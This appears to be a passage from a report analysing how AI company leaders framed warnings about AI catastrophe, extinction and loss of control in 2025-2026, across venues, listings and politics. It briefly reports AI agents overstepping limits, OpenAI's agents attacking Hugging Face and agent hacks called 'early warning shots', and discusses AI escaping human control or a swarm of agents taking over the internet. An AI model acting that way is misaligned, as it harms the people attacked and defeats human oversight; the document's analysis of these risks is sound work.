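The best sceptical account is *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already released its newest commercial models on 9 November, so it had current products to sell. It describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

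In Anthropic's favour, however, the newsletter also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market debut. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. A company about to sell shares has little reason to invent such a delay, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Although prospectuses list risks broadly, the disclosure is better evidence than the essay that the delay was real.

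Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the delay cost. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy them that day, and the price was recovering from a fall the week before. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the publicity was worth more to the company than the six-week delay cost it.

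Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In October, for example, he wrote that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times events leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious. This seems about right, since Anthropic has given up too much for this to be pure advertising, but the dropped pledge shows that its concern has limits.

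### Asking for binding laws

Both companies also asked governments to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Neither request directly burdened the company that made it, and a company that expected Congress to do nothing could safely ask for extensive regulation.

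The requests still fit the distraction argument poorly. The argument fits 2024 much better, when OpenAI, Google and Meta fought a California bill that Lovely describes as the first real American attempt at binding AI safety rules.

The capture argument is consistent with companies asking for regulation, so the details of what they ask for matter. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In a November essay, Amodei opposed both. But a draft Anthropic bill that leaked that autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Either Amodei changed his mind within weeks, or Anthropic was lobbying for more protection than his essay supported.

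His proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days is harder to explain as capture. The more a company relied on its own AI for research, the more the wait would hurt it, and Claude writes over 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Slowing this down would take away one of Anthropic's main advantages.

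Anthropic has imposed a waiting period of only 14 days on itself, and it exempts safety work. It wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as it will wait alone. A cynic would say that it is asking for a sacrifice it won't make, but a sincere company afraid of losing its lead might choose the same two waiting periods.

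## Whether the audience explains what was said

In March 2025, most of the large AI companies told the White House almost nothing about danger. The same month, Musk said on a senator's podcast that robots might annihilate humanity. One explanation for such contrasts is that company leaders talk about extinction to podcasters but avoid it with officials, customers and shareholders, who could make trouble for them. If so, whether the leaders seem to have retreated from their warnings depends on whether one follows what they say in Washington or on podcasts.

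Two other explanations predict much the same contrasts. Leaders may just be answering the questions they get, and senators may ask about China while podcasters ask about existential risk. Or the format may matter, because lawyers and press officers can soften a prepared text but not a live answer.

Some comparisons can separate these explanations. If the audience matters most, leaders should give officials a milder answer than they give podcasters to the same question. If the question matters most, they should give the same audience different answers to different questions. If the form matters most, each leader should be milder in prepared texts than in live answers, whoever is listening.

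### Warnings by venue

The table gives each man's strongest known statement in each kind of venue from January 2025 to early December 2026. Where he made several of the same grade, it gives one of the clearest. A dash means no statement is known, not that he avoided the subject. Company names in brackets mark documents issued by a company.

| Venue | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
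| Congress | Safety mention, 8 May 2025 | — | — | — |
| Submissions to government | Safety mention, March 2025 (OpenAI) | Catastrophe claim, March 2025 (Anthropic) | Safety mention, March 2025 (Google) | — |
| UN Security Council | Catastrophe claim, 23 September 2026 | Catastrophe claim, close to an extinction claim, 23 September 2026 | — | — |
| Summits and conferences | Catastrophe claim, July 2025 | Catastrophe claim, 17 September 2025 | Catastrophe claim, 4 December 2025 | Catastrophe claim, July 2025 |
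| Personal essays | Catastrophe claim, 30 November 2026 | Catastrophe claim, 12 September 2026 | Catastrophe claim, 14 July 2026 | — |
| Podcasts and press interviews | Catastrophe claim, autumn 2025 | Catastrophe claim, early 2025 | Catastrophe claim, 23 July 2025 | Extinction claim, 17 March 2025 |
| Product launches | Safety mention, 30 September 2025 | — | — | Safety mention, 9 July 2025 |
| Securities filings | — | At least a safety mention, 26 October 2026 (Anthropic) | — | — |

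Musk made the only unmistakable extinction claim in the table, and he made another in court in April 2026. The other three men have made almost no extinction claims since 2024, so they can hardly have been saving them for friendly audiences. A possible exception is a September 2026 remark about AI wiping out humanity, which Insider.gr paraphrased and attributed to Altman.

Two of Altman's other entries are also weak. His worry about an addictive video feed when he launched Sora counts as a safety mention only because he had called such feeds misaligned AI that June. The entry for interviews relies on a source that isn't strong, Red Hot Cyber's *Sam Altman* (2025), which reports him saying that even a bunker wouldn't keep people safe "if AI gets out of control".

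The type of audience might still explain who was warned of catastrophe. The weakest entries come from product launches, a securities filing, the Senate and two of the three submissions to the White House, all settings where a company is trying to sell something, raise money or influence policy. But the row for Congress is based on one man's testimony on one day, and both men who addressed the Security Council, an audience at least as official, warned of catastrophe.

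### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

Jack Clark of Anthropic addressed the United Nations Security Council about AI in July 2023. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), he named two central issues: the technology's inherent safety challenges and the political power that comes with developing it. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes the Council's September 2025 debate, where Secretary-General António Guterres and outside experts, not the heads of AI companies, gave the briefings.

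Loss of control was already on the agenda of the 2026 UN Security Council meeting before any company head spoke. France convened the meeting, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that it was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat said beforehand that the main aim was to draw attention to the risk of AI "losing control" in ways that affect international security. The diplomat wondered whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

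Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he told the Council "the dangers are real and imminent". Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he said AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and that he called for licensing of frontier AI. Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023 but had dropped the proposal by 2025.

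Altman spoke next and said he largely agreed with Bengio, but saw two main dangers rather than three. One was that "we could lose control of the future to AI". IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a detailed Chinese summary of the speech, explains that he meant AI advancing too fast for people to keep up or intervene when needed. He added that automating more of AI development could speed up progress sharply, which called for great caution. Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* reports that he wanted alignment and safety techniques to advance at least as fast as model capabilities.

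He also discussed the probability of catastrophe, though he gave no estimate of his own. He said the risk was unacceptable whether people put it at 10 percent, 12 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train a model unless they could make a very strong case that it would stay under human control.

Taken literally, a ban on any risk at all would end the development of powerful AI, since nobody can prove that a new model carries none. Altman's rule about training is looser, because a very strong case can still be wrong. He had good reason to reject even 0.1 percent, however. If each new model carried that risk independently, and companies trained 50 of them, the total would be

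1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The rule therefore depends on how strong a case must be and who judges it. He asked for national and international standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and letting countries verify compliance, so the companies would not be the only judges. He also asked for fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing news of threats.

The other danger was concentrated power. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, and that people had to reject that kind of power even when it would benefit OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him describing a crossroads between a world in which power was concentrated, decisions were opaque and AI was "something being done to" people, and one in which AI worked for them.

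Altman's wording was much graver than in the Senate sixteen months earlier, when he recommended "humility and some caution". This time he said the moment called for "extreme care". Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that he still warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism". He also said some remarks by people building AI were "so dystopian that they sound like the plot of bad science-fiction movies", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). It isn't clear whether he was mocking people who warn of disaster or people who look forward to a future run by machines. The second seems likelier, because he also said AI should be built for people, not to make the machines run faster for their own sake.

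Amodei said the two main risks were misuse, because AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and loss of control, because models might become too capable for their developers to control. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling this "the most important global security issue facing the world today". Like Altman, he said that no single company or country should dominate AI.

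His gravest statement was that AI, if people managed it poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Since 2024, he has not come closer to saying in his own words that AI could cause extinction. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a similar phrase from his January essay, about making sure that AI would not "go rogue and overpower humanity", but people can be overpowered and survive. A risk to humanity as a whole could mean that everyone might die, or that no country would escape the harm. It is therefore more cautious to grade the statement as a warning of catastrophe, though many listeners will have heard a stronger claim. The Associated Press report of the session, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), begins with the executives pleading with the UN to save "the world or at least its people".

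Amodei introduced the sentence with "I even believe", which suggests he knew it went further than the rest of his speech. He then said that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks, which gives critics who think the warnings are advertising a strong example.

He asked the Council for three things. Countries should first make narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons. They should also develop model evaluations that keep pace with the technology, and set common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News points out that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace earlier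 that month.

The third executive was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Although OpenAI's agents had attacked his company in July, he told the Council that "fear-based narratives" were a bad way to make decisions about AI. He considered the biggest danger to be "asymmetry", in which a few companies or countries have powerful AI and everybody else doesn't. His remedy was open-source models, which Hugging Face distributes. Altman and Amodei addressed the same audience on the same subject, so neither the audience nor the subject can explain why his message was so different from theirs.

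Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that America rejected any global scheme to control AI.

Altman and Amodei therefore warned an official audience of catastrophe when their own government didn't want to hear it. This is strong evidence that they don't tell officials only what officials like. But the Council was also a fairly safe place to ask for rules. The United States can veto its resolutions, so the Council was unlikely to restrict an American company.

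### The same speaker within a few weeks

Differences between statements made months apart may reflect what happened in between, so statements made close together give a better test.

Altman did not warn the Senate of catastrophe on 8 May 2025. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June, mentioned safety but did not warn of catastrophe either. If he had been hiding a graver view from the senators, the essay was a good place to express it, since he could choose the subject and nobody would interrupt him.

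At a Federal Reserve event in July, Altman said he feared that bad actors might use AI to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons, and that people might lose control of superintelligent systems. Less than three months earlier, he had made no catastrophe claim to the Senate, also an official audience. Also in July, he appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as saying "No one knows what happens next", which is unsettling but doesn't name a danger.

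Amodei's statements in early 2025 don't fit the audience explanation either. He gave ChinaTalk much the same warning about DeepSeek's R1 and biological weapons that Anthropic gave the White House in March. His interview at the Council on Foreign Relations that month is harder to use as evidence, because any emphasis on competition could have come from the hosts. CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* announced a discussion of American leadership and "strategic competition".

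Amodei's statements that autumn are better evidence that he adjusted to his audience. Five weeks after he gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, he issued *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which opens with the principle that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He then says he strongly agrees with recent comments by Vice President Vance, who was impatient with talk of safety. The White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering that October, so Amodei had an obvious reason to start with common ground. But this was also a prepared text, and nobody had asked him for odds.

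In February 2026 Altman suggested in a prepared keynote at a summit in India that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to manage AI's risks. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* describes the speech as increasingly hopeful towards the end. In live remarks a few days later, Altman said that the world was "not prepared" and called the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. He sounded more worried without a script, though the quoted remarks don't describe a catastrophe.

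By the time Altman addressed the Security Council, he had been rehearsing his arguments in public for months:

- On 1 July he proposed an American-led forum on AI standards in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports his argument that no single country should dominate the technology.
- On 23 August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports.
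- On 14 September he warned on X of both lost control and concentrated power, and used the same sentence about losing control of the future that he used at the UN nine days later.

Foreign ministers, newspaper readers and his followers on X thus heard largely the same message.

Amodei had also published his main warnings shortly before the session. In a policy essay that June, quoted by The Free Press Journal, he wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of current models, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published eleven days before the session, was more precise than his speech, but his wording at the Council was graver. If he had softened his message for officials, his wording there should have been milder.

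### What companies must tell investors

US law requires public companies to file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One section must cover the most significant risks to the company or its securities, and a false or incomplete report can lead to lawsuits, fines or criminal charges. Filings should therefore be less prone to publicity stunts than interviews are.

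*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched over 30,000 of these reports, from more than 7,000 companies between 2020 and 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 percent to 43 percent, and 26 percent mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section that describes their business. The study also classified 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms, by the type of risk they described. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also wrote increasingly about cyberattacks, fraud and AI's technical limitations, but many of the disclosures were generic or included little about how the company would reduce the risk.

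Such a steep rise probably reflects imitation and legal advice as well as worry. The SEC had repeatedly warned companies to be accurate about AI, and a company looks careless if it leaves out a paragraph on the subject after its competitors have added one.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond filings. They studied the world's 100 largest public companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them for 24 kinds of AI risk using a language model and human reviewers. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

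Even by this easy standard, 32 percent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the top 1,000 the estimate was 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent. The larger group is one tenth giants and nine tenths smaller companies, so the share among the smaller ones must be about

(62 − 0.1 × 32) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 65%.

Five risks made up over half of all the acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company acknowledged the concentration of power, racing at the expense of safety, or AI systems gaining dangerous capabilities. The 272 experts in a companion survey considered these among the most severe risks. Altman warned the Security Council about the concentration of power, and Hassabis complained in Paris about racing.

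Among developers of general-purpose AI, the most relevant group here, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. Biased decisions can already get a company sued, while misaligned superintelligence has not yet led to a lawsuit, so companies seem to decide which risks to acknowledge in official documents more by legal exposure than by severity. Because the study covers only public companies, it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were all private in December 2025, and can't show whether their leaders say something different in interviews than in those documents.

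Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 is closer to such a test. Tech Trenches noted its warnings that caution could slow progress and reduce revenue, which are risks to Anthropic's investors rather than risks AI poses to everyone. Prospectus rules lead companies to write this way. Investors would lose everything if humanity ended or the company went bankrupt, but they could sue only after a bankruptcy.

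A company could therefore leave extinction out of a prospectus even if its chief executive sincerely feared it. Including it would be more informative. SpaceX now owns xAI, and Musk has put the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 percent. If SpaceX's lawyers allowed that estimate in a prospectus, it would be much better evidence that the company took the risk seriously than a remark on a podcast.

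### Audience, question or form

AI company leaders have given different audiences similar answers to much the same question. Musk's estimates stayed within 10 to 20 percent whether he was talking to a conference, to Rogan or to Cruz at the White House. Amodei gave a Washington conference odds at the top of the range he had given on a podcast.

The question affects what leaders say more than the audience does. Altman warned the Senate of catastrophe in 2023, when Marcus and Blumenthal pressed him about his worst fear, but not in 2025, when senators mostly asked how to win the AI race. When France asked the Security Council's guests about loss of control, both Altman and Amodei said it could happen.

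An August 2026 letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks shows the same pattern. Rai reports that leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it with dozens of other organisations, and that it warned there might be only months to strengthen defences. Like the 2023 statement, it was a joint public warning, but its purpose was to persuade organisations such as hospitals to replace old software and improve their logins. Mentioning extinction would have been out of place, because hospitals can't prevent it with those measures.

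The questions leaders were asked therefore explain more of what they said than the audience does, though the two are hard to separate completely because audiences choose their questions. An administration that prefers to hear about competition will ask about competition, and the leaders' answers may then look like concealment even if they would have answered a different question frankly.

Company leaders don't always answer questions about disaster frankly, however. Fetterman asked Altman about the singularity, and Altman gave no warning of catastrophe. Perrigo asked Hassabis twice for the worst case, and Hassabis talked mainly about toxins. Musk sometimes raises extinction without being asked, as he did repeatedly in court against the judge's wishes.

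Those who say AI leaders have retreated from their warnings can fairly object that a leader who warns only when asked relies on his audience to know what to ask. Altman could have raised the danger unprompted in his opening statement to the Senate in 2025, but he used the statement to talk about learning to program.

Whether a warning is given live or in a prepared text seems to affect its kind more than its gravity. Probabilities come almost entirely from live answers, such as Amodei's 25 percent and Musk's 20 percent. Prepared texts more often explain how a disaster would happen and what to do about it. They aren't reliably milder, since Altman's gravest essay and Amodei's gravest sentence were both prepared.

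The main weakness in the argument that the question asked explains Altman's answers is that they may have changed because of events between his appearances. The two Senate hearings were two years apart, and the Security Council met sixteen months after the second. The Federal Reserve event is the best check on this because it came within three months of the 2025 hearing. It suggests that Altman was willing to warn officials of catastrophe well before the incidents of 2026.

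## Whether events explain when it was said

Altman's warnings became graver between his Senate testimony in May 2025 and his speech to the Security Council in September 2026. Any of four events in that period could explain the change: OpenAI's agents attacked another company, more than a thousand people at the leading laboratories asked for a way to slow AI down, the White House began to worry about the technology, and Anthropic prepared to go public.

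The order of events helps to choose between possible explanations for a warning's timing, because an incident can't have prompted a warning that a leader gave before it happened.

### One timeline

The leaders' statements seem at first to fall into four periods. They gave few warnings in official settings in early 2025, then published odds and long essays between September 2025 and January 2026. In spring 2026 they reportedly softened their language before stock-market listings. The warnings resumed in July.

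| Period | Events | What the leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Vice President Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" | Musk puts annihilation at 10 to 20 percent; Hassabis warns of losing control of AI; Altman gives the Senate no warning of catastrophe |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | Anthropic hires lawyers to prepare a listing | Altman warns a Federal Reserve event about loss of control; Amodei gives 25 percent and publishes his January essay |
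| February to June 2026 | Americans turn against data centres; the White House takes fright at Anthropic's Mythos model; SpaceX, which owns xAI, lists | Altman writes of "catastrophic harm"; Musk tells a jury that AI "could kill us all"; Amodei asks for mandatory testing |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; AI company staff publish an open letter; Anthropic discloses its own breaches | Hassabis proposes a standards body; Musk says the risk is "not zero" |
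| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Amodei calls for a slower pace; the other three support him; Altman and Amodei address the Security Council |
| October and November 2026 | Democrats win the midterm elections; Anthropic lists | Hassabis calls hacks by AI agents "early warning shots"; Amodei and Altman publish essays on 30 November |

The lack of warnings in early 2025 was mostly limited to testimony and official submissions, since Musk gave his odds in the White House. It also ended before September. In July 2025 Altman warned of biological weapons and loss of control, Hassabis called the risk to civilisation "non-negligible", and Musk gave odds of a "situation like Terminator". The warnings seem to start again with Amodei, perhaps because his 25 percent was easier to remember than any of the July warnings. He kept giving warnings that autumn, saying in a November interview,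 "We're thinking about losing control of the model," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

### The reported softening of spring 2026

The evidence that leaders toned down their warnings before the listings is thin. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an opinion piece from 17 June, argues that frightening warnings helped the companies raise money but then began to scare the customers they needed. It relies on Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who reported that some investors were asking founders, off the record, to stop terrifying customers. This is evidence of what some investors wanted, but the piece doesn't quote any founder who complied.

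Its recent examples of fear also have little to do with extinction. One is an op-ed by Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, about displaced workers. Another is a poll in which the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent in a year. If Amodei stopped repeating his prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs, employers might well feel calmer, but his view of whether AI could kill people would not change.

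The leaders' statements that spring were no milder than before. Altman wrote of "catastrophic harm" two days before Musk's testimony in April. In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, and Amodei asked for mandatory testing. The State of AI predicted that founders who had warned of extinction would start talking about uptime and compliance instead. Less than three months later, Amodei discussed on television whether AI would kill everyone.

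The four periods therefore need correcting. After a quiet spring in Washington in 2025, the leaders warned fairly steadily for more than a year, then much more often and more urgently in September 2026.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had resigned, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

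According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but told him privately that they were afraid. If he is right, the leaders' public statements understate what they believe, and a mild statement is even weaker evidence that they have changed their minds.

Coxon named no executive, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. But he gave up his Anthropic shares to speak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of them would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

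Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying he considered the risk from present models low, a remark much of the coverage left out. He was worried about superintelligence that might come from recursive self-improvement.

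Hubinger's estimate is better defined than Amodei's 25 percent because it specifies both the event and the period. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year, the same as the lowest rate implied by what Musk told Cruz. Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent, so that average is a minimum. He evidently doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, since it depends on systems nobody has built yet. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers give far lower figures.

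Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September. That week he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). He also saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic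 researcher's human extinction warning*). In 2023 he had already estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of a deadly AI takeover, but he had since changed his view of how soon it might happen.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the alarm at a defence conference on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and that "one well-written tweet" had brought together people's fears of change. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms. His history with Anthropic is a reason to treat his view with caution. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he had helped lead failed negotiations with the company over military use of its models, after which the Pentagon declared Anthropic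 a threat to its supply chain and Anthropic sued.

### How the chief executives responded

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's post. That weekend CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him about Coxon's warning and how likely he thought the risk was. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," Amodei said, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. He preferred not to give a single number, because the risk would be very low on some paths and higher on others. He repeated this argument in his November essay.

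It isn't clear how worried he said he was. In Hindustan Times' version, he says he used to talk in terms of such probabilities, then says in a new sentence that he thinks there is some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". If that is right, he was playing down a risk he had put at 25 percent a year earlier. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) punctuates the same words so that they could be an example of how he used to talk, in which case he gave no current estimate.

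Amodei also described Coxon's criticism in a way that favoured Anthropic, saying that Coxon was criticising the industry, not Anthropic, and had called Anthropic the most responsible company. Coxon may have said that somewhere, but he wrote in his resignation post that "neither company is acting responsibly". Amodei was harsher about the industry in another interview that weekend, saying of AI's risks, "For too long the industry lied," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

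| Speaker | Role in September 2026 | What he said that month | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Former Anthropic researcher | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Extinction claim |
| Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Extinction claim |
| Marks | Researcher at Anthropic | AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad within a few years | Extinction claim |
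| Christiano | New member of OpenAI's board | "Most people could die" after a permanent loss of control | Extinction claim |
| Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | A swarm of agents could take over the internet; he mostly agreed with Coxon | Catastrophe claim, and partial agreement with an extinction claim |
| Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | "We could lose control of the future to AI" | Catastrophe claim |
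| Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's proposal is correct | Safety mention |
| Musk | Head of xAI | "Dario is right" | Safety mention |

Everyone in the table who spoke directly of mass death was a researcher or a newly appointed director. The chief executives talked about control and the pace of development. Coverage often merged the two groups. For example, Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* says that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown because they all feared accidental extinction, but it quotes none of them saying anything that strong. The closest Altman came was a remark about AI wiping out humanity, which Insider.gr paraphrased.

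When Amodei agreed with Coxon, as when he signed the 2023 statement, he endorsed someone else's warning of extinction but left himself room to disagree with part of it. But his 2026 answer reached far more people who had never heard of the subject, because he was asked the question on national television.

### Stock-market listings

A stock market listing could lead a company to warn less, because fear puts off customers and investors, or to warn more, because danger makes its product sound powerful. Each explanation needs its own test.

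Amodei kept warning about AI while Anthropic prepared for a possible stock market listing, which is evidence against the idea that listings silence leaders. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported in early December 2025 that the company had hired a law firm to prepare, though it had not yet decided whether to go public. In January 2026, Amodei published about 20,000 words on how AI could go wrong. That September, two months before the shares went on sale, he called for the whole industry to slow down.

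Musk's statements don't fit this prediction either. He warned a jury of extinction in April, before SpaceX raised $75 billion by listing in June 2026, and talked of "amazing abundance" after the listing. If he had been worried about frightening investors, he would have done the reverse. But his lawsuit against OpenAI gave him another reason to give the warning when he did, so this is weaker evidence than Amodei's record.

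The prediction that companies warn more before selling shares fits the timing better. Tangermann (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human* that Anthropic was trying to raise money in January at a valuation of $350 billion. By September, investors were discussing a listing worth up to $2 trillion. But Anthropic has raised money so often that almost any warning would fall close to a sale of shares.

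Anthropic's first day of trading is a better test, because if fear sold shares, Amodei had reason to use it that day. Instead, when he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, he said of machine intelligence that people had "a rare opportunity to shape it for the better" (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026)). The prospectus did include a warning that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but listing risks is a standard part of a prospectus.

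Eleven days later, with $81.3 billion raised, Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to halt models like his. He had asked for much the same in June, before the sale was over, so the end of the sale probably doesn't explain the essay. Altman's gravest essay came out the same day as Amodei's, while OpenAI was preparing for its own listing, possibly in 2027. Listings may therefore explain the cheerful tone of the ceremony, but little else in the timeline.

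Some critics thought the listing itself showed that Anthropic had abandoned its principles. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that safety advocates published an open letter the week of the listing against the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", and that Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day shares began trading.

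### The political climate

If leaders said what the Trump administration wanted to hear, we would expect few warnings while it dismissed AI safety and more after it began to change its mind, around May 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Mythos was so good at finding ways to attack software that officials considered it a risk to national security. The White House started discussing government reviews of new models before release, a Biden administration idea that Trump officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

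This explanation fits the official statements of early 2025 but not Amodei's as well, since he gave his 25 percent estimate in Washington and published his January essay while the administration was still hostile. The political climate seems to have affected what leaders asked for more than what they feared. Amodei recommended transparency laws in January, then proposed mandatory tests in June, after the administration had changed its position.

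The administration hadn't fully changed its mind. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins" the AI race, TheWrap reports. Michael gave his speech two days later, and all four leaders still backed a slower pace after that.

The midterm elections of 3 November came too late to have caused the warnings of September, but they may have shaped the essays of 30 November. According to The Business Times, sweeping Democratic victories and public concern about AI had made safety laws more likely. Amodei's September essay had started with what companies could do voluntarily. In November he wrote mostly about what Congress should require, which would make sense if he thought Congress might now act. Altman and Brockman still relied on agreement among laboratories, so the elections explain less about their essay. Also on 30 November,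 Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on keeping humans in control, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

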